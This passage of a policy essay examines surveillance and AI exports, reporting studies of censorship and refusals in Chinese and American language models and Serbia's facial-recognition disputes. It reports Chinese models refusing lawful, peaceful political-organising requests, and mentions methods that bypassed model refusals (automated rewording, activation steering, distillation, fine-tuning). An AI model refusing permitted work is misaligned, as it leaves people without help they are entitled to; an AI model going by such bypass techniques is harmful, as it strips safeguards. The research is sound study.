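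Buyers who want cameras from different makers to work together don't have to rely on ITU standards. ITU's *Intelligent visual systems and services*, which sets out the remit of the video surveillance group, mentions ONVIF, an industry forum that has published common interfaces for security equipment since 2008. A city could build a highly intrusive network from compatible equipment without consulting any ITU standard. The American export programme asks companies about cybersecurity standards but doesn't mention surveillance standards.

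Researchers could test this fairly easily with a collection of police tenders. ITU Recommendations have distinctive numbers, and those on video surveillance mostly begin with F.743, H.626 or H.627. Researchers could search the tenders for these numbers, see which countries use them, and check whether the systems those countries bought record more about people than systems bought without reference to the standards. The hardest part would be getting the tenders, since many governments keep their surveillance contracts secret.

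## Language models as exports

Language models are easier to examine than camera contracts because anyone can ask many models the same question and compare the answers. Premise 2, that exported AI carries values, therefore has better evidence for language models than for other AI exports. But most of that evidence concerns what models write about China, and a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta would use a model mostly for other things.

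### How a model acquires political leanings

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. The model picks up views that are common in that text, including views that governments have spread. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese-language part of an open training collection with news articles that China's Publicity Department had scripted or that an official propaganda app had carried. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with those articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

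The developer then has people or another AI system rate the model's answers, and trains the model further to make the preferred kinds more likely. Developers also use this stage to teach a model what to refuse. Both stages change the model's parameters, or weights.

A model's operator can add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Elon Musk's company xAI has acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot, Grok, steered it towards a particular political topic. The operator can also add a filter, a separate program that blocks certain questions or answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of 646 politically sensitive topics on DeepSeek's own service, in which some requests produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

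Downloading an open-weight model provides only the weights, while the system prompt and filters stay on the developer's servers. A ministry that downloads a Chinese model therefore gets a different product from one that subscribes to the company's service. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China very differently from a group of mostly Western models, but the version on Amazon's cloud did not. Amazon may have run the model without DeepSeek's filters or changed something itself.

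Still, some censorship is built into the weights. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes how changing the internal calculations of a downloadable model from Alibaba's Qwen family as it ran stopped it from refusing political questions. That would not have worked if an outside filter had been blocking the answers.

### Tests of Chinese models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models, most of them from 2023, 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10 to 60 per cent of the time, while no other model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as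 a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain most of the gap on the political questions.

A newer study gives a better idea of what these restrictions protect. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested four Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, four American ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and two small open-weight models, one from each country. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the place names and the word for the government. The same request might concern Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented towns. The models refused these shares of the requests in English:

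| Models | China | United States | Invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when asked about Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models refused requests for help organising people more often than requests that only criticised the government. They refused 23.6 per cent of requests that only expressed support for the government, but 53.7 per cent of those that asked for help mobilising people in its favour. Researchers have found a similar pattern in Chinese social media censorship, which tolerates some complaints but suppresses anything that could bring a crowd together. The models were less selective than the censors, however, because they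 also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone.

For a foreign buyer, the second column of the table matters more than the first. It suggests that a Chinese model in a Kenyan ministry would be less likely than an American one to help residents organise, though much more likely than if those residents lived in China. This is an extrapolation, because the foreign cities in the main test were American. Even so, most of the restriction protects the government in Beijing and would do little for a president in Nairobi.

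Liu and colleagues also tested plainly harmful requests, to see whether the Chinese models were especially cautious about political ones. The Chinese models' extra caution on political requests was 18 points, but with only eight models, a gap that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.243). The gap disappeared when the team excluded GPT-4o and Gemini. Broad claims that Chinese models refuse more political requests therefore depend a good deal on which models a study includes.

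The US government has run its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025 CAISI found that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. A test of Kimi K2 Thinking that November is more useful for judging exports, because it covered other languages. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, and CAISI found minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic.

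The Commerce Department also promotes American AI abroad, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That is a reason to check the results against independent ones, which mostly agree on the direction of the slant but disagree about languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of three Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics, which found almost the same evasions in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The tests used the companies' chatbots, which may have had filters that worked in every language.

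CAISI has since published assessments of three stronger Chinese models, but none of the assessments measures censorship. They cover DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026), GLM-5.2 (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026), and Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The best evidence on censorship in current models comes from other sources.

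*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested nineteen models on true claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Ten models treated these claims much like other political subjects. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of ordinary requests but only 18 per cent of requests involving these claims, and Kimi K3's compliance rate fell by 64 percentage points. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of 200 such prompts before they reached the model, so a buyer who ran the weights on its own computers would avoid some of that restriction.

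Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of questions to models as recent as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and GPT-6.1 Sol for the testing company Vals AI. Recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refused to answer, but their answers often endorsed the Chinese government's position. An exception was GLM-5.3 Flash's answer when asked whether China violates human rights, which began with "Yes" and cited the United Nations. Ozerov also found that Chinese models leaned less towards Beijing when the system prompt said they worked for a US company, and usually when they ran as coding agents.

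His measure counts an answer as pro-China if it describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", so it partly measures distance from Western opinion, and a fair answer about China's railways could raise a model's score. Balance is just as hard to define. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the German company Aleph Alpha tested Chinese models on 967 sensitive topics and judged only 17 to 41 per cent of their answers balanced.

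### Slant in American models

American models also have ideological leanings, though not all the same ones. Buyl and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), asked popular models to describe prominent political figures in the UN's six official languages, then compared the moral judgments in the answers. Models from different parts of the world judged people differently, and so did the same model in different languages. The American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values. A government that buys an American model therefore gets the outlook of the company that made it, and there may be no single set of American values for Washington to export.

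Language may matter more to buyers than party politics. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their language. Where the state had more control over the media, commercial models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, described the government more favourably in the local language. The companies need not have intended this, since the models learn from what people publish in each language, and censors have already removed some of it. An autocrat who buys an American chatbot for his civil service could get one that describes his government more favourably in the national language than in English. The finding is a correlation, but the team's more detailed work on China supports it.

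Ozerov found the same effect in most of the American models he tested in Chinese, though it was much smaller than in Chinese models. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested eleven models from American, Canadian, French, Chinese and other companies, and found that their neutrality also varied with the language of the prompt. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) covers models from seven American and Chinese companies, and found that some models played down controversies about their own makers.

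Studies that use American models as the baseline will miss any leaning those models share. In the audit of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, it answered sensitive questions about American politics much as the mostly Western comparison models did. That could mean that none of them has a slant on American politics, or that all have the same one.

### What Beijing and Washington require

China regulates the content of generative AI directly. Its 2023 interim measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu explain that a service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator before release. In 2024, 238 generative AI services completed the registration. The regulator audits companies afterwards, and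 during a campaign between April and July 2025 it reported that some had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) found that Chinese models follow these rules more closely than foreign ones, though the gap narrows in commercial matters. The rules may also have changed how models behave. In Pan and Xu's study, ChatGLM, the only Chinese model that predated the measures, refused far less often than later Chinese models. But a single early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu do not claim that regulation caused the difference.

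The measures mainly concern what people in China can read. Foreign users probably get the same restrictions because releasing one model is easier for a company than releasing two. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), however, in a report by Republican chairmen, calls open-weight release a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence. Dependence is a fair worry, but it is different from spreading an ideology. China can also reply that buyers can inspect and alter an open-weight model, which subscribers to a closed American service can't do.

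*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), issued as Executive Order 14319, applies only to the language models that US federal agencies buy. It directs agencies to choose models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means accuracy, objectivity and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order mainly targets diversity, equity and inclusion, and one of its examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Under the order, the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models in the private market.

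OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, turned the principles into contract terms. A vendor that refuses to correct violations can lose its contract. Agencies may also ask whether a vendor modified a model to comply with another government's rules. This could expose Chinese censorship, but it would also cover changes made for European law. The Energy Department began applying the memo in May through its *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

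The terms of President Trump's order barring "woke" AI from federal dollars don't apply to sales abroad. At the signing, Trump said that other countries did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models either, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The same day, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which calls for the United States to have leading open models founded on American values, partly because such models could become global standards. Where the plan explains those values, it mentions free speech and objective truth and opposes "social engineering", but it doesn't mention elections or independent courts. It also directs CAISI to check Chinese models for party talking points and censorship, so Washington is still pressing for free expression, but in a competitor's product.

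### Whether neutral means democratic

A neutral model and a democratic one would often give the same answer. A student could use either to learn what happened in Tiananmen Square or what an election observer found, even if the ruling party disliked the findings. If Washington applied its truth-seeking principle to exported models, residents of many countries would get a better source of information than their own newspapers.

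Neutrality and support for democracy can require different responses to a request for help. Suppose an interior ministry wants a plan for discrediting an opposition newspaper. A strictly neutral model would write the plan, and would also help the newspaper's editor reply. But the ministry has police and tax inspectors, so equal help would benefit it more. A model that favoured democratic institutions would refuse the ministry's request. Liu and colleagues used 96 requests of roughly this kind, on subjects such as rigging elections, censoring the press and staging coups. A refusal can protect self-government or obstruct it, depending on what the user wanted.

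There are still reasonable arguments for neutrality. An elected government has reason to distrust a foreign product that decides which of its requests are legitimate, and a company in California has no mandate to supervise Kenya's interior ministry. But someone has to decide what counts as neutral. The executive order treats "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as parts of a harmful ideology, a political judgment that many Americans dispute.

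The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, has drafted standard terms based on the two principles. The privacy group EPIC and three other organisations objected that the principles are undefined and would let an administration press developers to change their models for political reasons (EPIC, 2026). The agency removed an earlier requirement that models produce outputs for "all lawful purposes". Courts and a constitution limit what is lawful in the United States, but in an export contract with Myanmar's junta the same phrase would have permitted almost anything the generals chose to legalise.

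### What a buyer can remove or add

A government that downloads a model can change the model's leanings by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples the government chooses. Refusals are the easiest thing to remove. Without using the weights, Liu and colleagues ran an automated search for new wordings that got answers to 74.5 per cent of the English requests the Chinese models had first refused. The edited model in *Refusal Steering* also gave a balanced answer about young people's views of the Chinese political system, with no sign of a swing to anti-Chinese propaganda.

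A buyer can also train a new model on the answers of an existing one, a method called distillation. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American company CTGT did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the distilled model answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models, sells distilled models, and doesn't know why the censorship did not carry over.

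Subtler leanings probably last longer. Ozerov found that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen favoured Beijing less, but that the original slant could still show through. The China Media Project, a research group, warns that programmers who publish "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek may be looking for the wrong thing, because Chinese propaganda aims to guide opinion as well as to silence it. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* cites a study that found party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers on non-political topics as well. Missing knowledge is another obstacle. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) describes Qwen as having "no memory" of Tiananmen Square. Removing refusals won't help if a model never learned about an event, so the buyer has to supply that information.

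Adding a slant to a model may take less work than removing one. Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open-weight American model whose training text included little Chinese, on news that the Chinese state had scripted. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. A state news agency that publishes 20 articles a day would produce that many in 320 days. The model was small and dates from 2023, so a current one might need more, but a government with a press office already has articles it could use.

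CAISI notes that users who host an open-weight model themselves can also get round its safeguards. A ministry could remove a model's refusal to help rig an election as easily as its refusal to discuss Taiwan. This is awkward for the Action Plan, because buyers could also remove any American values built into an open model.

AI Singapore, a government-funded national programme, builds models called SEA-LION for South-East Asian languages. After adapting Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025. Its main aim was to improve how the models handle languages such as Indonesian and Thai, and a programme with that aim could easily leave a foreign model's answers about Chinese politics unchanged. The choice of Qwen also suggests that buyers can switch between American and Chinese models mainly on quality. Most governments have far fewer engineers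 to spare for this work than Singapore, and will probably run whatever they download with few changes.

### The diplomatic retreat

None of these studies measures diplomatic pressure, and the dates give little support for a link with the American retreat. China issued its content rules in 2023, and Chinese models were already refusing political questions that year, while the United States was chairing the Freedom Online Coalition. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 gave more formulaic official answers than earlier versions of R1. That model came out in May 2025, four months after Washington began its cuts, but the Chinese regulator was also in the middle of a campaign then, and the campaign is a much simpler explanation for the change.

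In the United States, the administration that cut democracy aid also issued the neutrality order, but the order's text is about American arguments over race and sex. If the retreat has affected American models, the effect should appear in how often they help a government censor its press or watch its opponents. Researchers could test this by giving the same requests to American open-weight models released before and after January 2025, since copies of the old ones don't change. Any difference would have several possible causes, including the neutrality order and the companies' own decisions to make their models refuse less.

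## Whether outside pressure changed what was built

Premise 3 is that outside pressure helped decide which values exported AI carries. Trade before 2025 doesn't settle whether this is true, because American aid and Chinese camera sales grew together for years. A better test is to compare the predictions of premise 3 and rival explanations for the years after the American cuts.

### Three explanations and their predictions

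Outside pressure may have restrained both the companies selling AI, which feared sanctions and bad publicity, and the governments buying it, which feared losing aid. If so, rights safeguards should now weaken in most places, with new contracts allowing longer retention periods and requiring fewer audit logs, and companies abandoning limits they once announced. The change should be greatest in the countries that relied most on American money.

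Alternatively, buyers may decide what gets built, and may always have done so. The trade study found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China in years of unrest, which fits this view. If buyers do decide, the retreat should change little. Police forces would still buy more as prices fall, but their purchases would grow no faster in countries that lost American grants than in similar countries that never had them.

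It is also possible that pressure mattered only in contested cases, where someone in the country could use it. A warning from Brussels is useful to an opposition deputy or a privacy regulator in a country that still has both, but nobody in Myanmar's government had to respond to one. If so, as pressure fades, safeguards should weaken first in weak democracies and change little in autocracies.

| Explanation | Autocracies after 2025 | Weak democracies after 2025 | Sellers after 2025 |
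|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure restrained everyone | Safeguards weaken | Safeguards weaken | Companies drop their limits |
| Buyers decide | Little change | Little change | Companies supply what customers ask for |
| Only contested cases | Little change | Safeguards weaken first | Little change, except in sales to these countries |

Counting cameras won't show which of the three explanations is right, since cheaper and better software would spread surveillance under any of them. Researchers would have to compare countries that lost a lot of American support with similar countries that lost little.

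In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to pursue surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms. This early sign from the sellers' side fits the view that pressure restrained everyone, but a single company's change of policy could have many causes. Google cited global competition over AI when explaining the change, and it had kept the pledge through Trump's first term.

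### What democracy aid achieved

The best-known evidence that pressure works concerns aid. In *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2003* (2007), Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and Seligson studied 165 countries and separated democracy aid from other American assistance, which earlier studies had often combined. Their statistical model gave each country its own trend, so it did not count progress a country was already making as an effect of aid. They also tested whether Washington had simply sent money to countries where democracy was already likely to advance.

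By one estimate, an extra $10 million in democracy aid raised a country's score on Freedom House's 13-point scale by about a quarter of a point that year, several times the change expected in an average country. At that rate, a $2 million programme would add a twentieth of a point, which few residents would notice. The effect is real but modest, and the estimate does not directly measure changes in police technology.

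Later studies qualify this result. A follow-up by the same team for USAID found that democracy aid achieved less where the United States also gave a lot of military aid, which is consistent with the mild treatment of friendly autocrats. Agnes Cornell found the clearest gains in one-party regimes, which fits poorly with the idea that pressure matters mainly in contested cases. Sebastian Ziaja found that countries did better when they received democracy aid from many donors, perhaps because local reformers could choose among several models. If he is right, the exit of the largest donor does harm beyond the lost money.

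A 2021 review by Gisselquist, Niño-Zarazúa and Samarin for the UN University's development institute found that aid aimed at democracy had a better record than general development aid. None of these studies tests whether a country with more democracy aid buys less intrusive surveillance. Estimates of what new aid achieves also don't show how quickly the gains disappear when the aid stops. Courts that learned to question the police may keep doing so, while a newspaper that can't pay its staff closes within months.

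### Serbia's cameras

Serbia is the best-documented case in which critics at home and abroad opposed a particular system. After the police began installing Huawei cameras in Belgrade, the interior ministry had to assess their effect on privacy. Three Serbian groups found that the assessment did not meet the legal requirements, and the data protection commissioner agreed, according to Statewatch's *Serbia*. Slobodan Nedeljković, a ministry official, later told parliament that the police were not using facial recognition, partly because of the commissioner, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Biometrics in Belgrade*.

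In September 2021 the ministry then published a draft Law on Internal Affairs that would have given mass biometric surveillance a legal basis. The government dropped the draft within weeks. A second version appeared in December 2022, after meetings with experts and civil society groups, but the government withdrew it that same month, leaving Serbia with the cameras but no law on when police could use them to recognise faces.

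Campaigners credit pressure for the withdrawal, as the title of EDRi's *Serbia withdraws a proposed Biometric Surveillance Bill following national and international pressure* shows. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, got its account from a Serbian member, the SHARE Foundation, which had led the campaign and had an interest in its success. The evidence for foreign influence is better in 2022, when a group of members of the European Parliament wrote to the prime minister, Ana Brnabić, to warn that biometric surveillance of this kind was unacceptable and prohibited in the EU. But European Western Balkans' *Withdrawal of the Draft Law on Internal Affairs in Serbia* (2022) says only that the letter "perhaps" contributed, and gives more weight to the opposition and to citizens who threatened mass protests.

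The government gave different explanations. In 2021 President Vučić said the political moment was wrong for the law, as Global Voices' *The future of mass surveillance in Serbia* (2023) reports. The Centre for Asian Affairs suggested in *What's Next for Huawei's Safe City Project in Belgrade* (2021) that the government might be shelving the draft only until the elections due the following spring. In 2022 the government promised broad consultations so that everyone could understand the law's purpose, according to the SHARE Foundation. These explanations are self-serving, but they are compatible with the campaigners' account. A president worries about a bill's timing when voters dislike it, and foreign criticism can increase that dislike.

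The third draft came out in April 2026 and did not mention biometric technology. On paper, opponents of facial recognition had won three times, most recently more than a year after the American cuts. If the loss of American pressure had mattered most, this draft was an obvious chance for the ministry to put the clause back.

The Geopost's *Serbia copies Russia and Iran to track dissidents* (2026) carries a report that the ministry has bought and installed two facial recognition programs for the police, NeoFace Watch from NEC of Japan and FindFace from the Russian firm NtechLab. The claim that both are installed rests on one anonymous ministry source, though some older evidence supports it. The ministry's 2019 procurement plan listed an NEC facial recognition system, but the ministry never published the tender. In the same year the non-profit Qurium found a FindFace server in Serbia, and in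 2020 an NtechLab founder named Serbia among the company's markets. Neither the ministry nor either company responded to requests for comment.

Other public bodies have gone ahead more openly. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) found that institutions across Serbia had bought video systems with facial recognition over three years, although experts told its reporters that the law does not allow such surveillance. The Belgrade weekly Vreme reported that cameras on 200 city buses in Novi Sad send footage to software that can recognise faces and store up to a million profiles. Biometric Update reported in *Serbia’s surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit* that the national network has 8,000 cameras and that installation continued after the 2022 withdrawal.

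Serbia therefore supports two of the explanations. Public opposition, with some European help, repeatedly kept a power out of the law, as the contested-case view predicts, but officials still acquired the equipment, as the buyer-led view predicts. The mix of suppliers also counts against a simple version of premise 4, that whatever fills the gap will carry different values. Serbia's police shopped in China, Japan and Russia, and also bought Swedish forensic software that can search for faces.

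The absence of a biometric clause may even be a drawback, because a law could have required a judge's approval or a log of searches, whereas officials who run software in secret have no statutory conditions to meet. But Serbian critics argued that the second draft did not deal with the basic problems of such an intrusive technology, according to EDRi's *SERBIA*, and a weak law would have made mass face searches lawful without making them safe.

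### The conditions attached to Europe's money

The European Union's funding conditions complicated the fight over the third draft. Serbia must adopt a new Law on Internal Affairs to receive part of its money from the EU's Growth Plan for the Western Balkans. The condition covers police independence from the minister during investigations and protection against torture, but it does not specifically address facial recognition. Serbia missed the original deadline of June 2025, and its one-year grace period ended in June 2026.

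The National Convention on the European Union's *Joint Comments on the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2026), from a platform of civil society groups that follows Serbia's membership talks, argues that the ministry rushed the text to avoid losing the funds. The ministry published nearly 300 articles for a 20-day debate that ran over the Easter holiday, so the public had only 14 working days to read them. Two other complex bills were open for comment at the same time.

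The draft left out biometrics but was still not liberal. The convention counted more than 60 provisions that let the minister decide important matters, and objected that the text punished employees for harmful public statements without protecting whistleblowers. The Belgrade Centre for Human Rights' *Statement concerning the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2026) warned that the draft would let police ban people from public places for 15 days after large-scale disorder, and extend the ban repeatedly. The ministry improved on earlier drafts in one respect, by barring the minister from deciding how police handle an individual case.

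A deadline tied to funding gives a government a reason to pass something. The convention notes that the EU is supposed to judge how Serbia adopts a measure and whether the measure meets its aims, so Brussels could still refuse to pay for a bad law. In July 2026 parliament passed a weapons law that had gone to public debate alongside the police draft. The police law is not among the acts named in Tanjug's *Serbian parliament concludes extraordinary session, passes all 18 agenda items* (2026), but the article lists only some of them.

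### Pressure that failed and pressure that looked hypocritical

American pressure on Serbia's technology has mostly concerned China. In 2020 Vučić signed an agreement in Washington that committed Serbia to banning 5G equipment from untrusted suppliers. Soon afterwards Huawei opened an innovation centre in Belgrade, and Manojlović's *Srbija i Huawei* describes cooperation as intensifying. *Deep Down in the Stack*, by the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, still described Huawei as a key partner for the country's 5G launch.

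Martinović reports in *Američki kredit i evropska oprema* that the state operator, Telekom Srbija, says its 5G network so far runs on equipment from European makers. The headline links this choice to an American loan. If the loan did influence the choice, Washington still has leverage over Serbian technology after its retreat from promoting democratic norms, and is using it to decide who supplies the network. That arrangement would not cover police cameras.

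Uganda shows the limits of pressure on an entrenched government. In August 2023 the World Bank stopped new lending after Uganda passed a harsh law against homosexuality, and from January 2024 the United States removed Uganda's trade preferences over human rights violations. Parliament did not repeal the law, and the bank resumed lending in 2025. Neither penalty concerned surveillance, but a government that kept the law under that pressure was unlikely to give up a camera network it had already paid for.

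Democracies have also undermined their own case. According to *A Digital Prison*, Amnesty International's 2024 report, Norway gave Serbia's interior ministry tools for extracting data from phones, made by the Israeli company Cellebrite. Amnesty documents cases in which the authorities used Cellebrite products to unlock a journalist's and an activist's phones, then infected the phones with spyware. Krstić reports in *Veoma zabrinjavajuće* that Bulgaria's surveillance export licences, which Human Rights Watch criticised, also covered Serbia. Jakonic (2026) reports in *Evropska komisija zabrinuta zbog nalaza HRW o mogućim zloupotrebama špijunskih softvera* that the European Commission then said it was concerned about possible spyware abuse in Serbia.

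In 2023 Serbia's police also used EU funds to buy some of their equipment from Papilon, a Russian company under American and EU sanctions, according to The Geopost's *Serbian police used EU funds to buy technology* (2026). A Commission spokesman said that Brussels might ask for a refund. These cases give Serbia's interior ministry an easy reply to criticism of its cameras, though they don't show that the criticism was wrong. They also suggest that Europe could protect Serbians more easily by controlling what it supplies than by lecturing their government.

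Surveillance of the Serbian government's critics appears to be getting worse. In a notice published with *Total surveillance law proposed in Serbia*, the SHARE Foundation confirmed that advanced spyware had targeted at least 14 people in the country since the beginning of 2026, including student activists and a member of parliament, and called this Serbia's largest documented wave. The timing fits the contested-case prediction, since Washington had cut its media aid the year before. But student-led protests are at least as good an explanation, because they gave the security services a new motive regardless of what Washington did.

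### Who presses now

The restraint and contested-case explanations both depend on how much pressure has gone. In June 2026 Youngs and Carothers found that other established democracies had kept many of their commitments but had not substantially expanded them. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden have cut democracy aid since early 2025 as part of wider reductions. Britain reduced its aid budget to 0.3 per cent of GDP and cut democracy work disproportionately, though it has also taken on the role of co-chair of the Open Government Partnership.

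There are exceptions. Sweden, the European Commission and the European Endowment for Democracy gave extra money to some local groups that had lost American grants. Switzerland made democracy one of its main foreign policy goals and offered to bring democratic governments together. The EU pressed harder in Moldova, Ukraine and Serbia, all of which want to join it. Europeans have also become more active on human rights at the ITU.

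Outside the EU's neighbourhood, European governments put security and trade first. The EU sanctioned only 19 people or bodies under its global human rights regime in 2025, and it deepened cooperation with autocracies in the Gulf. Its proposed budget from 2027 would increase external aid but end the separate fund for democracy and human rights. The Commission argues that this makes spending more flexible. Youngs and Carothers worry that migration control and security will absorb the money, and they note that the same budget still reserves a share for climate.

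Democracies in Asia, Africa and Latin America have not filled the gap either. Brazil and South Africa took Trump's reversal as proof that their old suspicion of Western democracy promotion was right. The Organization of American States gave its democracy secretariat only $5.2 million of its $92 million budget in 2025. A group led by Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Spain and Uruguay has begun projects on algorithmic transparency, but it has few resources.

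Youngs and Carothers see one possible benefit in the American exit, which some supporters of democracy welcome because it separates the cause from Washington's other interests. Those interests had long made it suspect. That could eventually make criticism of a camera contract more persuasive in Nairobi than when an American diplomat voiced it. For now, no government has taken over organising the others, and some are still waiting for the United States to return.

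This uneven pattern offers a way to test the three explanations. Serbia lost American support but faces more European pressure than before, while many African buyers lost American support and gained little to replace it. If pressure restrains governments, safeguards should weaken more in the African group. If buyers decide, safeguards in each group should depend on local protests, crime rates and budgets. A fair comparison would need several countries in each group, because Serbia's protests alone could distort the result.

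### European AI rules as a model

Europe also influences other countries when they choose to copy its laws. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts systems by risk. It prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions that the SHARE Foundation's *EU AI Act and its implications for Serbia* describes as very limited and subject to robust oversight. It also sets strict requirements for other remote biometric identification.

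Serbia is writing an AI law with the same risk tiers, from prohibited to minimal-risk systems, according to NALED, a Serbian business association. Serbia too must pass its law by the end of 2026 to collect Growth Plan money. In October 2026 the law was still a working version, not yet an official draft, and elections were approaching. Ana Toskić Cvetinović of the rights group Partners Serbia says the text looks almost copied from the EU act but leaves out some parts Serbia needs most.

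Vreme's *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri* sets out one critic's objections to Serbia's draft AI law. The government would appoint the head of the new AI agency and approve its budget, so the agency could hardly act independently. The draft drops the monitoring role that the European act gives civil society and academics. It also copies the EU's exemption for defence. In the EU, that exemption leaves defence to each member state's laws, but the draft would be Serbia's only AI law, so no other law would regulate military AI there.

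Serbia is importing a European legal text while removing the institutions that would make it work. American pressure seems more likely to give way to this pattern than to the Chinese law that some fear buyers will import. There is a similar risk in Kazakhstan, Geedge's first foreign customer. The AI law it adopted in November 2025 also sorts systems by risk and bans some uses, but its government faces much weaker courts and newspapers than Serbia's does.

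The EU has meanwhile softened its own position. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk uses such as biometric identification from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies need to comply were not ready. The delay would not affect the ban on live police use, which took effect in February 2025. It would affect searches of recorded footage, the kind that a police force with thousands of cameras and a long archive is most likely to run. A government drafting a similar law can cite the delay as a reason to wait.

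### Courts, regulators and reporters in buyer countries

Pressure from a buyer's own institutions can sometimes succeed where no foreign government's has. Buenos Aires started a facial recognition system in 2019 to find people on a national list of about 40,000 fugitives. A local digital rights group, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, took the city to court. It emerged that the city had requested biometric data on millions of people from the national identity registry. The city said it had made the requests for other lawful purposes.

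A judge suspended the system in April 2022. That September another judge ruled its introduction unconstitutional, mainly because the city had switched it on without the oversight its own law required, so nobody was checking who searched for whom. An appeal court upheld the main findings in 2023. The ruling didn't hold that facial recognition is always unlawful, but the city could not restart the system until the supervising bodies were working. In Serbia, by contrast, critics have not managed to stop the software already installed.

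Outsiders played a small part. A UN privacy expert criticised the system in 2019, and Human Rights Watch later objected that the fugitive list included children. But the case depended on Argentine law and litigants, and the ruling came three years after the UN expert's criticism. The outcome is good evidence for the contested-case view, because the same complaint would have failed without an independent court.

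Serbia's data protection commissioner had a similar effect for a time, when an official cited the commissioner to explain why the police were not using facial recognition. The justice ministry published a draft data protection law on 30 July 2026 that would require operators of high-risk AI to carry out an impact assessment and obtain the commissioner's opinion, according to Mijatovic in *Serbia's draft Personal Data Protection Law*. The draft also limits the storage of video footage to six months. But it covers police and security data in a separate part, where the general rules apply only secondarily, so the police may be able to keep footage for longer. According to Toskić Cvetinović, the draft would also restrict people's rights when organisations process their data for AI.

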